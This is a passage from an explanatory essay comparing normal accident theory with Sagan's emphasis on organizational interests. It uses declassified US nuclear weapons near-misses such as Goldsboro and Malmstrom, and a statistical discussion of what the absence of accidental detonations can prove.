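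He concluded that nuclear power and nuclear weapons could do so much harm that society should abandon both. However, as Collins explains in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Perrow also thought that nuclear weapon systems were so complex and prone to failure that too few of their parts would work together to cause a catastrophe by accident. This would satisfy only the "never" half of the always/never dilemma, because the same failures could also prevent a valid order from being carried out.

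If Perrow is right, a nuclear command staffed by honest, careful and well-trained people should still have near-misses, including some that begin in the safety devices themselves. His mechanism explains much less about why one command learns from a near-miss and another, with equally complex weapons, does not. Confusion and overload might account for some of the difference, and so might officers who understood what had gone wrong but had reasons not to report it. Perrow later credited Sagan with showing that the theory should give such group interests more emphasis.

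## The case that conflicting interests belong in the theory

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the Berkeley group's theory and Perrow's against formerly classified records of American nuclear weapons operations. He concluded that Perrow's theory better explained the accidents and near-misses he found there, but that complexity and tight coupling were not the whole explanation.

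Perrow's encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, says Sagan thought bounded rationality and group interest needed more emphasis. Bounded rationality refers to the limits on what people can know and work out. In a large organization with high turnover and awkward deadlines, problems and solutions may be matched almost at random, and a base may repeat a mistake because the officer who understood it has moved on. With group interest, someone understands the problem but has a reason to leave it alone. The two are easy to confuse because the problem goes unfixed in both cases. Perrow had explained the delayed warning about the Davis-Besse reactor mostly in the first way, as an important memo lost among many others. But the remedies differ, since a better filing system helps an organization that forgets problems and does little for one whose members don't want them recorded.

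### Units that want other things as well

Sagan argued that the units within an organization want to avoid accidents but also want more output, a larger budget or promotion for their members, and that these goals sometimes conflict with safety. Perrow had attributed such conflicts, like those between sales and production departments in every firm, to the way organizations divide up work rather than to difficult personalities. Sagan saw the same divisions in the armed forces, where the people who operate a weapon often have different interests from their commanders, and a single service has different interests from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Even a president or general who puts safety first has to act through these units.

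Perrow's entry describes a large reinsurance company, which insures other insurers, that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than from the premiums themselves. It hired more traders and cut its staff of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to rate each property, and the company encouraged them to accept risky ones because these brought in more money to trade. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the trading profits more than covered them. Everyone at the company did what it rewarded, and the public suffered the harm. A nuclear command would have a similar problem if its headquarters earned credit for readiness while crews and nearby towns bore most of the risk of an accident.

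### Blame and silence

Perrow had already noticed that owners prefer to blame an operator, because retraining one person is cheaper than redesigning a plant. Sagan was more interested in how a failure is interpreted afterward, a point he developed in a 1994 essay. *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013), a review of how safety researchers have treated power, cites his argument that even when an organization cannot hide a failure, "the most powerful actors" often get their preferred interpretation accepted. The blame then falls on the operator, while a faulty design or a bad decision higher up goes uncorrected.

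Dekker and Nyce apply this to two Boeing 737s that suddenly rolled over and crashed shortly before landing. Boeing's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal, like drivers who panic and hit the accelerator instead of the brake. Investigators eventually found that the units that power the rudder needed a very expensive repair. After the repair, no 737 crashed that way again. Boeing's representatives may have believed what they said. Interests can affect an inquiry without anyone lying if the people who face a large bill are slow to doubt the cheaper explanation.

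An operator who has seen a colleague take the blame for a badly written procedure has good reason to keep quiet about his or her own close calls. The leaders never learn that the procedure is bad, so they leave it in place, and the next person who makes a mistake because of it looks careless too. Sagan observed that the politics of blame makes it very difficult to learn from accidents, even though the harm they do makes learning very important.

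The people with the least power also have the most to fear from an investigation. Dekker and Nyce describe a nurse who was convicted of manslaughter after a fatal medication error. A doctor had written an ambiguous, unsigned order for the drug. The order disappeared a few days after the patient died, so the nurse could not use it in her defense. It may simply have been lost, but even without proof of a cover-up, other nurses would have had reason to conclude that reporting an error was dangerous.

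The main weakness of Sagan's mechanism is that silence is hard to document, because a successful cover-up leaves the same record as an organization with nothing to hide. Dekker and Nyce cite the tanker Stuyvesant, which leaked about a million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Alaska two years before the Exxon Valdez disaster. The oil never reached the shore, and the leak went largely unnoticed. They suggest that apparent luck in such cases often turns out to involve organizational power, but they name nobody who hid the leak, and the lack of oil on the beaches seems enough to explain why it got so little notice. Suppression is easiest to prove where internal documents contradict what an organization said at the time, which is why declassified archives were so valuable to Sagan.

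### Loyalty to the unit

Weick and the Berkeley researchers valued socialization because it let junior people act alone and still do what their superiors would have wanted. Sagan thought that strong loyalty could also encourage cover-ups. Members of a crew that lives and trains together, apart from civilian life, may come to see an outside inspector as a threat to their friends, and the closer they are, the more they may resent anyone who reports a mistake.

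Training people to speak up may not be enough. Dekker and Nyce describe hospital programs that encourage junior members of a surgical team to question senior surgeons. But residents, who are surgeons in training, still need letters of recommendation from those surgeons. Dekker and Nyce also quote the sociologist Susan Silbey, who argued that talk of "safety culture" obscures differences in interests and power and often makes the lowest-level workers responsible for safety.

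On the aircraft carriers, by contrast, intensely socialized sailors spoke up when they saw a danger, and their officers encouraged it. Loyalty seems to produce silence mainly where superiors treat reporting bad news as disloyal. Sagan's argument therefore works better as a warning that a strong culture can lead a unit to hide its mistakes than as a prediction that every close-knit unit will do so.

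Dekker and Nyce object more broadly that safety researchers usually treat power as a possession, which some people hold and use against others, when it is really a process present in all of organizational life. They may be right, but their view is harder to test. A researcher can check whether a commander who punished a crew received fewer reports the following year, but it is much less clear what would count as evidence against the claim that power is everywhere.

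### Why anyone builds a dangerous system

Interests also help explain why dangerous systems exist. According to Perrow, Canadian nuclear reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. American utilities adopted a design from the Navy's nuclear program, where reactors were smaller and did not have to produce huge amounts of power continuously. They then enlarged it, to an unsafe size in Perrow's view, because larger plants were cheaper to run per unit of power. That business decision contributed to the complexity and tight coupling that later confused the operators at Three Mile Island.

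The people who make such decisions seldom face consequences for them, because a bad accident becomes a catastrophe only with bad luck. After the Bhopal gas leak, the U.S. government counted seventeen releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. In every case some other condition was missing, such as the right wind or a crowded neighborhood. Perrow suggests that the rarity of catastrophes may be an important reason elites keep building risky systems.

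A conflicting interest need not be selfish. Borrie writes that the United States kept its aging Titan missiles, whose liquid fuel made them especially hazardous, in service longer than was safe because it wanted bargaining chips for arms control talks with the Soviet Union. Reducing both countries' arsenals was a respectable national purpose, but the crews who maintained the missiles still bore a risk for reasons unrelated to whether the missiles were needed for war.

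### Sagan's table of the two schools

Sagan summarized the dispute in a table, which Borrie reproduces. In slightly different words, it runs as follows.

| Subject | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | They are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Safety | The organization's priority | One of several competing objectives |
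| Redundancy | Duplication makes a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Duplication adds complexity, makes the system harder to understand and encourages risk-taking |
| Authority | People on the spot need the freedom to respond to surprises | Complexity calls for decentralized authority, but tight coupling calls for central authority |
| Culture | Shared values lead operators to respond consistently and well | Intense military discipline, socialization and isolation are incompatible with democratic values |
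| Training | Constant operations, training and simulations maintain reliability | Nobody can train for events that are unimagined, too dangerous or politically unacceptable |
| Learning | Organizations learn from accidents by trial and error, helped by anticipation and simulation | Denial of responsibility, faulty reports and rewritten history cripple learning |

The entries in the right-hand column draw on more than one theory. Perrow's mechanism alone explains the entries on accidents and authority. Those on safety and learning depend on interests, since people have little reason to deny responsibility or falsify a report unless they gain by it. The entries on redundancy and training involve both. For example, an exercise may leave out a scenario because no planner thought of it, or because rehearsing it would embarrass someone. The entry on culture is a different kind of objection, because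 military discipline could make weapons safer and still be something a democracy should not accept as a general model.

According to Borrie, Sagan found that the American system for controlling nuclear weapons had all the characteristics in the right-hand column. This could mean that Perrow was right about complexity, Sagan was right about interests, or both. Scholars who reviewed the book soon disagreed about which.

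### The reaction of both schools

Perrow reviewed Sagan's *Limits of safety* in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994 and welcomed group interests and power as an enhancement of his own theory. The publisher's page for the book quotes him as saying that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". In a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow described interests as another reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable.

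This was a bigger concession than Perrow made it sound, because his original argument did not depend on anyone's motives. If interests help cause accidents, a manager can reasonably reply that he will change the incentives. Perrow could still call such accidents inevitable if conflicts of interest are as firmly built into organizations as feedback loops are into a reactor. He did believe that conflict is built in, but experience on the carriers suggests that good management can keep it from doing much harm.

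In a 1993 review essay on Sagan's book for *Sociological Forum*, the sociologist Lee Clarke wrote that its stories "drive a wooden stake through the heart of rational choice nuclear deterrence theory". According to Borrie, supporters of nuclear deterrence often argue that countries with nuclear weapons know how terrible an explosion would be and therefore take every necessary step to prevent one. This argument treats a country as a single careful person, but Sagan described air force units, headquarters and weapons crews that each had interests besides safety to protect.

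Clarke's metaphor goes too far, because deterrence theory is mainly about whether governments will choose to start a nuclear war, and a hidden near-miss does not show that they would. Sagan's conclusion was narrower. He doubted that a nuclear war could happen only if political leaders decided it was in their country's interest.

La Porte replied, in the same 1994 exchange as Perrow's review, that Sagan had caricatured the Berkeley school. He had some grounds for complaint, because Sagan's table makes the school look more confident than it was. Sagan attributes to the school the belief that organizations can learn from accidents by trial and error, but Rochlin's criteria rule that out for an organization's main task. The table also presents safety as the priority, whereas La Porte and Consolini had described leaders who gave priority to both safety and performance.

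Sagan was fairer to the school when he denied, in a passage that *High reliability organizations* reproduces, that its common assumption was "a naive belief" in perfectly rational human beings. Borrie summarizes the assumption as the view that well-designed organizations can compensate for the frailties of individuals. This is plausible, but Sagan's evidence about interests challenges it directly. An organization compensates for one person's mistake when a second person notices and reports it. If the second person would suffer for reporting it, the organization may do no better than the individual.

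The charge of caricature also limits what La Porte can claim for the theory. If the school claimed only that some organizations manage some hazards very well, Sagan's near-misses do not refute it. But then the theory gives officials and the public none of the assurance they would want about nuclear weapons.

### Hopkins's objection

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins thought that Perrow had accepted Sagan's additions too readily. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins (1999) argued that Perrow's theory covered only a very small category of accidents, had ill-defined concepts, appeared to be wrong in some crucial respects, and was of little use to policymakers. He also criticized the attempts to expand the theory with ideas from organizational sociology, including interest groups and power. These, he wrote, "actually replace rather than expand the theory".

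Perrow's own definition of a normal accident supports the objection, because it requires failures to combine in an unforeseen way. If a manager ignores a known hazard to protect a budget, and the hazard then causes an accident, somebody foresaw it. The accident was preventable, and complexity may have had nothing to do with it. Including such cases makes the theory apply to many more accidents, but removes what made it distinctive.

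In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) questioned the theory's founding example. He contrasted Perrow's claim that technology makes some major accidents inevitable with an alternative explanation. The plant's history offers some support for both, since the combination of failures baffled the operators, but people had also neglected known problems beforehand.

### What each explanation predicts

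One way to judge Hopkins's objection is to ask what each explanation would lead an observer to expect.

If complexity were the whole explanation, the number of near-misses would depend on the equipment and how tightly its parts were connected, and not much on how commanders treated bad news. Investigators who had every report would still be surprised by the next accident, and reforms after one accident would do little to prevent another. Perrow's entry summarizes a case like this from a study by Scott Snook. Two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying United Nations peacekeeping officials, even though the weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past for a closer look. Many small mistakes and mismatches between organizations had combined, in an operation where more than 1,000 earlier flights had gone well. Hundreds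 of corrective measures followed, and most were irrelevant. Nobody in Perrow's summary gains from the mistake or hides a warning about it.

Interests alone would produce a different pattern. Trouble would appear in simple systems too, as it did with the missing medication order and the reinsurance company's inspectors. Known hazards would last longest where one unit was in danger and another had to pay for the repair, and official explanations would tend to favor whoever controlled the investigation. Changing the rewards would change the record even if the equipment stayed the same. If a commander promised not to punish honest mistakes, for example, the number of *reported* near-misses should rise, although the weapons would be no more dangerous.

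Some predictions depend on both complexity and conflicting interests. For example, a punitive commander should do more damage at a missile base than at a truck depot. In a simple system, a hidden fault usually leads to the failure an engineer would expect. In a complex system, a trivial fault may matter only when it combines with two others, so engineers need reports of trivial faults to discover the dangerous combinations. Those faults are also the easiest to hide, because nobody was hurt.

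Complexity should also make blame easier to shift. When several causes combine, each party can truthfully point to a cause that was someone else's fault, and the most powerful party can usually get its version accepted. When a single part breaks in plain view, the cause is harder to dispute. If this is right, official explanations of accidents should need correcting more often in complex systems than in simple ones.

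Conflicting interests can create complexity even where the technology has little. Clarke studied the response to dioxin contamination in an eighteen-story government building in Binghamton, New York. Perrow considered the accident itself a simple component failure. But public and private organizations then fought over its cause, the size of the risk, who was responsible and who would control the cleanup. Their dealings became so entangled that one failure led to another. A related danger is that several backup safeguards may fail together if the people who perform them share a reason to ignore problems.

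Perrow seems to have had this kind of interaction in mind when he wrote that risky systems magnify the effects of group interests. Sagan's conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, is more cautious and describes a separate effect for each condition. Complexity causes added safety devices to produce hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Tight coupling makes failures spread quickly, and parochial interests limit what people learn.

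Hopkins was right that a theory that includes interests is no longer the 1984 theory. It explains more accidents, and it gives up the claim that motives hardly matter. But "replace" is the correct word only if interests alone can explain the accidents, and that depends on the kind of accidents that occur. If most near-misses with nuclear weapons turn out to be single, preventable errors that someone preferred not to report, complexity adds little to the explanation and Hopkins is right. If small faults that people concealed keep turning up among the causes of later, more complicated failures, Sagan was right to keep both interests and complexity in the theory.

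## What the nuclear record shows about complexity and self-interest

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan explains that he studied American nuclear commands because he expected them to be a difficult test for his own argument. Most observers regard the American armed forces as highly professional and firmly under civilian control. Sagan reasoned that if interests and complexity cause trouble even there, they should cause more in countries whose armed forces are less professional or less obedient. He also chose the American commands because far more evidence was available about their operations than about any other country's.

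The American forces are a harder test of the theory's claims about self-interest than of its claims about complexity. Professional discipline ought to keep parochial interests in check, so if they cause trouble there, they probably do so elsewhere. But Sagan describes large arsenals as complex by necessity and tightly coupled by design, because they have to retaliate promptly, and the United States had one of the two largest. The American arsenal is therefore a favorable case for Perrow's theory. Sagan recommended that the United States and Russia become more like some newer nuclear states, which keep few weapons and store their components away from missiles and aircraft. So American near-misses are weaker evidence about the dangers of complexity in a country with a dozen bombs in a vault.

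Sagan also had to decide what to count as a failure. No accidental nuclear explosion or war had occurred, so counting disasters would have favored the optimists. He looked for near-misses in formerly secret files and asked whether the commands had reported them, understood them and changed their procedures, as high-reliability theory predicts. Three of his cases date from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962.

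### A test launch from Vandenberg

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had ten intercontinental missiles for testing. At the start of the crisis, Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them. The tenth, an Atlas, kept its test vehicle because it was due for a test flight that week, and the base launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on October 26. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute, quotes Sagan's account in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Leaders in Washington were closely following the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but they had given no further order for the test and did not know that an American missile was in the air.

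Soviet intelligence might have learned that the base had armed its missiles and then mistaken the test for the start of an attack. Sagan found that nobody in the responsible organizations had thought this through. Krepon points out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962, so its leaders were less likely to see the launch.

Complexity explains most of this case, although nothing broke. The people running the tests kept to their schedule while those running the alert armed the missiles they had. Each decision made sense separately, but together they created a danger because both took effect at the same base in the same week. Krepon raises the possibility that the base commander wanted to send the Kremlin a message, but has no evidence for it and asks readers for more information. Without that evidence, inattention is the simpler explanation.

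The Air Force had planned and approved the test in advance, and a command does not normally file an accident report about a successful test, so the lack of a report can be explained without a cover-up. Nobody learned the lesson because nobody saw that there was one, which reflects bounded rationality rather than self-interest.

### The officers at Malmstrom

At the height of the crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana tampered with their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently. This was a serious violation of the missile's safety rules. An investigation followed the crisis, but someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had been able to do.

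Sagan described the episode at a conference shortly before *The Limits of Safety* appeared. Connor reported the talk in the British newspaper *The Independent*, in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, under a headline that included the claim that the American military had "nearly caused nuclear war". Sagan's evidence on Malmstrom shows only that the officers gave themselves the ability to launch without authorization, not that any of them intended to use it.

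Complexity explains very little here, because the officers acted deliberately and knew what their changes would do. Self-interest in the ordinary sense is not an obvious explanation either, since they had no promotion or budget to gain from breaking the rules. They may have feared that an attack would cut them off from their headquarters before an order arrived. If so, they put the "always" half of the always/never dilemma ahead of the "never" half, a choice that belonged to the president.

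Self-interest is a much better explanation for what happened afterward. Whoever altered the evidence protected the officers, and perhaps their commanders, from blame. It also left senior leaders unable to correct a problem they did not know about. Of the four cases considered here, this is the only one with direct evidence that people hid a safety problem, so Sagan's argument about interests depends heavily on it. It establishes that people in a professional force can cover up a dangerous violation, but one case cannot establish how often they do.

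### A simulated attack on Tampa

On October 28, the North American Air Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the continent, received a report that a nuclear-armed missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. No explosion followed, and officers then discovered that a radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and that the control room had mistaken the simulation for a real attack. According to Sagan's book, the radar had coincidentally picked up a satellite at about the same time, which seemed to confirm the report.

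This is close to the kind of event Perrow described. The same system served for both practice and real warning, a test and a satellite interacted in an unplanned way, and a missile from Cuba would have arrived before anyone could trace the error. The officers learned that the warning was false by waiting to see whether Tampa was hit, which works only if nobody retaliates before the first warhead is due.

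Nobody gained from the mistake, and it can be explained without a selfish motive. The failure to learn from it is harder to explain. According to Sagan, the armed forces did not change the relevant procedures after any of these three incidents, and American commanders repeated the same accident-prone operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973. A similar mistake with a training tape caused the false warning of 1979. By then, the equipment and most of the people had changed. An embarrassed command might have wanted to forget the 1962 incident, but ordinary turnover could also explain why it was forgotten.

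Sagan says that in all three cases higher authorities either did not receive a report of the safety problem or did not recognize it. The Malmstrom officers' superiors did not receive an honest report. At Vandenberg, everyone responsible knew about the launch, but nobody saw the danger. Only the failure to report honestly is clear evidence for Sagan's addition to Perrow's theory.

### The bombs at Goldsboro

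In the fourth case, on January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Engineers from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety, examined the remains and wrote two reports in February. The government released much fuller versions in 2021, and the National Security Archive (2022), a research group at George Washington University, republished them with a commentary.

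The bombs had pins that kept them from producing their own electric power. The crew could remove the pins by pulling cords that ran to the cockpit, but when the aircraft tore apart, the breakup pulled the pins out. One bomb, which the engineers called Weapon 1, then behaved as it would have over a target. Its power came on, its parachute opened, its timer and batteries started, and it produced a firing signal when it hit the ground. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still in the "safe" position and prevented a nuclear explosion.

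In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the chance of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before such a weapon could explode. The crash showed that the number of mechanisms was a poor measure of safety. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 Sandia review, which explains that once the bomb fell with its generator armed, the later steps followed as a "natural consequence". Controls that looked like separate barriers to an accident were successive steps in a normal attack, and one violent event could set them off in order.

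The parachute on Weapon 2 did not open, so some of its batteries never started. However, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned its safety switch to "armed". It also damaged the switch's contacts, without which the weapon could not detonate. The same type of switch had prevented a disaster in the other bomb, but in Weapon 2 it failed on impact.

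In an internal film that Wellerstein transcribes, a Sandia engineer says that some people could conclude that the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could say that all but one switch had operated. According to the film, people or faults had accidentally operated this kind of switch in "some 30-some incidents" with other weapons. In 1969, Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, checked a popular account of the crash. He found serious errors, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed about the danger. KVPR (2013), a public radio station, quotes his conclusion that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

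Complexity explains the event well, but interests help explain the earlier decision to fly such weapons at all. Earlier bombs had kept their nuclear material in a separate capsule until the crew armed them, which made an accidental nuclear explosion almost impossible. In the late 1950s, the armed forces introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material already inside, and wanted part of Strategic Air Command "fully armed and ready" at all times. A 1959 Sandia study, apparently drafted by the physicist Carl Carlson, concluded that safety was now a matter of "playing percentages". Readiness suited Strategic Air Command's mission and its standing among the services, but it was also national policy, and many people with nothing to gain from it thought it necessary.

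The cords are a partial counterexample to the view that commanders resist safety measures. In February 1959, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, complained about them and proposed an arrangement he thought would work better in operations. Removing the cords served both Power's operational interests and the safety of the weapon. A program to remove them was under way by the time of the crash but had not reached these two bombs. The delay could be ordinary slowness, since nothing suggests that anyone tried to block the change.

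Reporting inside the government worked much better than at Malmstrom. Experts from two laboratories and the Atomic Energy Commission investigated, and within weeks Sandia's analysts recommended speeding up the change for every related bomb on airborne alert. By January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was telling colleagues that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented a nuclear explosion in the North Carolina crash and in another in Texas. He cited the crashes to argue against delegating launch authority. After several more accidents, Sandia reconsidered its safety criteria.

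Goldsboro was easier to learn from because a crashed bomber is hard to hide from superiors and engineers can examine a damaged switch without accusing anyone. The public had to wait much longer to learn about it, and official accounts still differ on details. According to the 1961 analysis, the crash pulled the pins from both bombs, while the 1987 review mentions only one.

### How many incidents there were

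The largest published count is Schlosser's list of at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968, or about sixty-three a year. The list counts weapons, so a single fire in a storage building could add several, and most of the incidents were evidently not serious. It ends too early to include some well-known accidents. Blair recounts one from 1980, when a maintenance worker at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that punctured a fuel tank. The resulting explosion threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

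The danger of a serious accident varied from year to year. Before sealed-pit weapons, an aircraft could crash and the bomb's ordinary explosives could go off without any risk of a nuclear explosion, because the nuclear capsule was elsewhere. Counting such a crash together with one like Goldsboro makes the accident total less useful.

The incidents also differ in what they show about the people involved. In December 1964, at a Minuteman silo in South Dakota, someone checking the security system repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse. This fired a small rocket on the missile, and the section containing the warhead fell about seventy-five feet to the floor. The Air Force had asked the weapons laboratories for help but was ready to move the warhead without it. A laboratory official advised waiting for people who knew the design, because static electricity might set something off. They arrived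 the next day, and the warhead came up safely in a nylon cargo net. High-reliability theorists could fairly claim this as a success, since expertise counted for more than rank. But Sandia's report recommended that the laboratories respond to future accidents "whether requested or not", so its staff evidently did not want to depend on the Air Force to call them.

These counts can't be turned into rates, because nobody has published how often something could have gone wrong. Thirty-odd accidental operations of a safety switch would be alarming in a few hundred flights but much less so in a million. Strategic Air Command's bombers flew about twenty million miles on airborne alert around the time of the Cuban crisis without a reported accident. That record should be weighed alongside the test tape and the Vandenberg launch.

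### What zero detonations can prove

The optimists' best evidence is that no nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Waltz argued that every country with nuclear weapons had managed to control them, even in the early years, when the weapons were crude and relations between the countries were at their worst. He expected new nuclear states to do the same because they have "every incentive" to avoid an accident that might bring retaliation. The near-misses can fit this view because, as the Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledges, only one or two things went wrong in most of them. Blair, who is no optimist, gives part of the credit to the "herculean and sometimes heroic efforts" of safety engineers and the people who handled the weapons.

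There have almost certainly been no accidental nuclear explosions. A command can hide a broken rule, but it could not have hidden a four-megaton explosion in North Carolina, which would have spread fallout over thousands of square miles. The remaining question is how much the absence of such explosions can prove.

If the chance of an accidental explosion somewhere in the world is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without an explosion is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p*, with 95 percent confidence, of about 3.6 percent a year. The rule of three, a common shortcut that divides three by the number of years without an event, gives 3/81, or about 3.7 percent.

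| Constant yearly risk | Chance of no explosion in 81 years | Chance of at least one in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | More than 99.9% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 2% |
| 1% | 44% | 18% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 52% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 88% |

The clean record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of ten percent. It does much less to distinguish a risk of one percent from one in a million, although a government should treat them very differently. The actual risk could be far below the upper limit. Even a low risk matters because, as Scouras (2021) explains in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, if the yearly risk of nuclear use stays constant and above zero, the chance that it eventually happens approaches 100 percent.

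After reviewing its safety criteria in the late 1960s, Sandia adopted a standard of no more than one accidental detonation in a million years for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The upper limit on the rate from the historical record is about 37,000 times as high. Confirming the standard from experience alone, at the same level of confidence, would take about three million years without an accidental detonation. Engineers therefore have to rely on tests and analysis, which can miss the kind of interaction that armed the bomb at Goldsboro.

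The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. Bombers stopped flying routine alerts with nuclear weapons after a crash near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and later weapons have better safety devices, so the danger was probably concentrated in a shorter period. If nearly all of it fell within ten years, getting through those years without an explosion would be compatible with a risk as high as 26 percent a year. The improvements make weapons safer now, but they also mean that the absence of explosions after 1968 is weak evidence about how dangerous the 1960s were.

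The same calculation works with accidents instead of years. If each of the thirty-two serious accidents on Schlosser's list carried the same independent risk of a nuclear explosion, the fact that none caused one would be compatible with a risk of up to nine percent per accident. The limit should be higher because some of the weapons had no nuclear capsule inside and so could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

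Officials have nevertheless treated the absence of a detonation as reassurance. In the mid-1970s, a formal review of the American stockpile could not determine how likely some weapons were to detonate in a fire or crash. Acting on that uncertainty might have meant replacing the whole stockpile. According to a Sandia history published by the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that because no accidental detonation had occurred, they could do more studies and improve the weapons gradually. The record was then about thirty years long and could not have ruled out a risk of nine percent a year. The officials may have believed their conclusion, but it was also the most convenient one for them, as Sagan's theory predicts.

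In *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book, Sagan wrote that "accidents will happen" and that American policy too often seemed to assume otherwise. He objected in particular to keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. He has not argued that the weapons are bound to explode soon, and his objection does not require a precise estimate of the risk, only a judgment that such readiness is not worth the additional danger.

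### Which failures reach the archive

A *Contemporary Sociology* reviewer, quoted on Princeton University Press's page for *The Limits of Safety*, thought the book would change minds "through sheer volume of its data". The volume is impressive, but anyone who searches archives for near-misses will find some. Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, just as the Berkeley group had studied only organizations with good records, so he could not show how often American commands handled a problem correctly.

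This matters more for some of Sagan's claims than for others. A few well-documented cases are enough to refute the belief that a professional military under civilian control never hides a dangerous violation. But Sagan also concluded that parochial interests severely limit what organizations learn, which is a claim about how much those interests matter in general. Supporting it properly would require a sample of incidents chosen regardless of outcome, including those that a crew reported promptly and a commander corrected.

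Concealment biases the sample in the opposite direction. The Goldsboro crash left wreckage, two bombs and a laboratory investigation, while the Malmstrom violation left little besides falsified paperwork from an inquiry. Declassified files will therefore tend to include too many mechanical accidents and too few deliberate violations, and a researcher who simply counted cases would probably underestimate self-interest. The size of this bias is unknown, and if a theorist can attribute every missing case to a cover-up, the theory cannot be tested. Sagan's evidence from Malmstrom is valuable because he did not have to assume concealment.

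The armed services also seem to have been reluctant to share information well before the Cuban crisis. Carlson had to collect accident data for his 1959 study from services that did not want to provide it. He recommended that the Defense Department set up a channel for reporting every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission, which suggests that no adequate channel existed. The services may have wanted to protect their reputations, their control over the weapons or legitimate military secrets.

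Secrecy still makes these motives hard to separate. William Stevens, a retired Sandia official, wrote a history of the laboratory's safety work in 2001 and tried to keep it at the lowest level of classification so that more specialists could read it. He prepared a shorter version for that purpose, but the Department of Energy classified it as secret. The National Security Archive requested the history in 2014 and published a censored copy in 2022. The department may have been guarding weapon designs, but Stevens also named officials who, in his view, had evaded responsibility for safety, so the secrecy could also have protected their reputations.

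Other countries' records are thinner, and important facts can take decades to emerge. Researchers learned only in 2002 that the captain of a Soviet submarine had reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis, while American ships were trying to force the submarine to surface. Soviet procedure required the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded the captain to surface instead. Scouras presumes there were other close calls that the public still does not know about.

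The four American cases partly support Hopkins's objection that explanations based on self-interest replace Perrow's theory instead of extending it. Malmstrom fits the objection, since complexity explains almost nothing about the deliberate violation and cover-up there. In Vandenberg, Tampa and Goldsboro, however, small events interacted in ways that nobody had foreseen, as Perrow's theory predicts. To support Sagan's combined theory, a case would have to involve someone concealing a minor fault that later contributed to a complicated accident, and none of the four clearly does.

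The safety switch at Goldsboro comes closest to linking concealment with an unsafe weapon. Sandia knew of more than thirty accidental operations of such switches, and two years before the crash the armed services had been slow to hand over accident data. The link is still a conjecture, but if some of those accidental operations happened before January 1961 and the services kept them from the engineers, then concealment helped leave a four-megaton bomb dependent on a switch that was less reliable than its designers believed.

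## How a measure or a rule can replace the mission

An organization can depart from its purpose while its members believe that they are doing their jobs well. Unlike a cover-up, this does not require anyone to know that something is wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton called it the displacement of goals in a 1940 article, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*.

### Rules, allies and scores

Merton argued that a large organization works only if each office can rely on the others to act the same way every time, so it writes rules and demands strict devotion to them. Training instills that devotion, and a career with regular promotions and a pension gives officials a lot to lose by breaking the rules. Merton thought that organizations instill more devotion than the work requires, much as engineers build a bridge to bear more than its expected load. The surplus makes officials dependable,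 but it can also lead them to treat the rules as absolute, and then they cannot adapt to a case that the rule-makers did not foresee.

His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had been away in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. The officials applied the rule correctly and gained nothing by refusing him.

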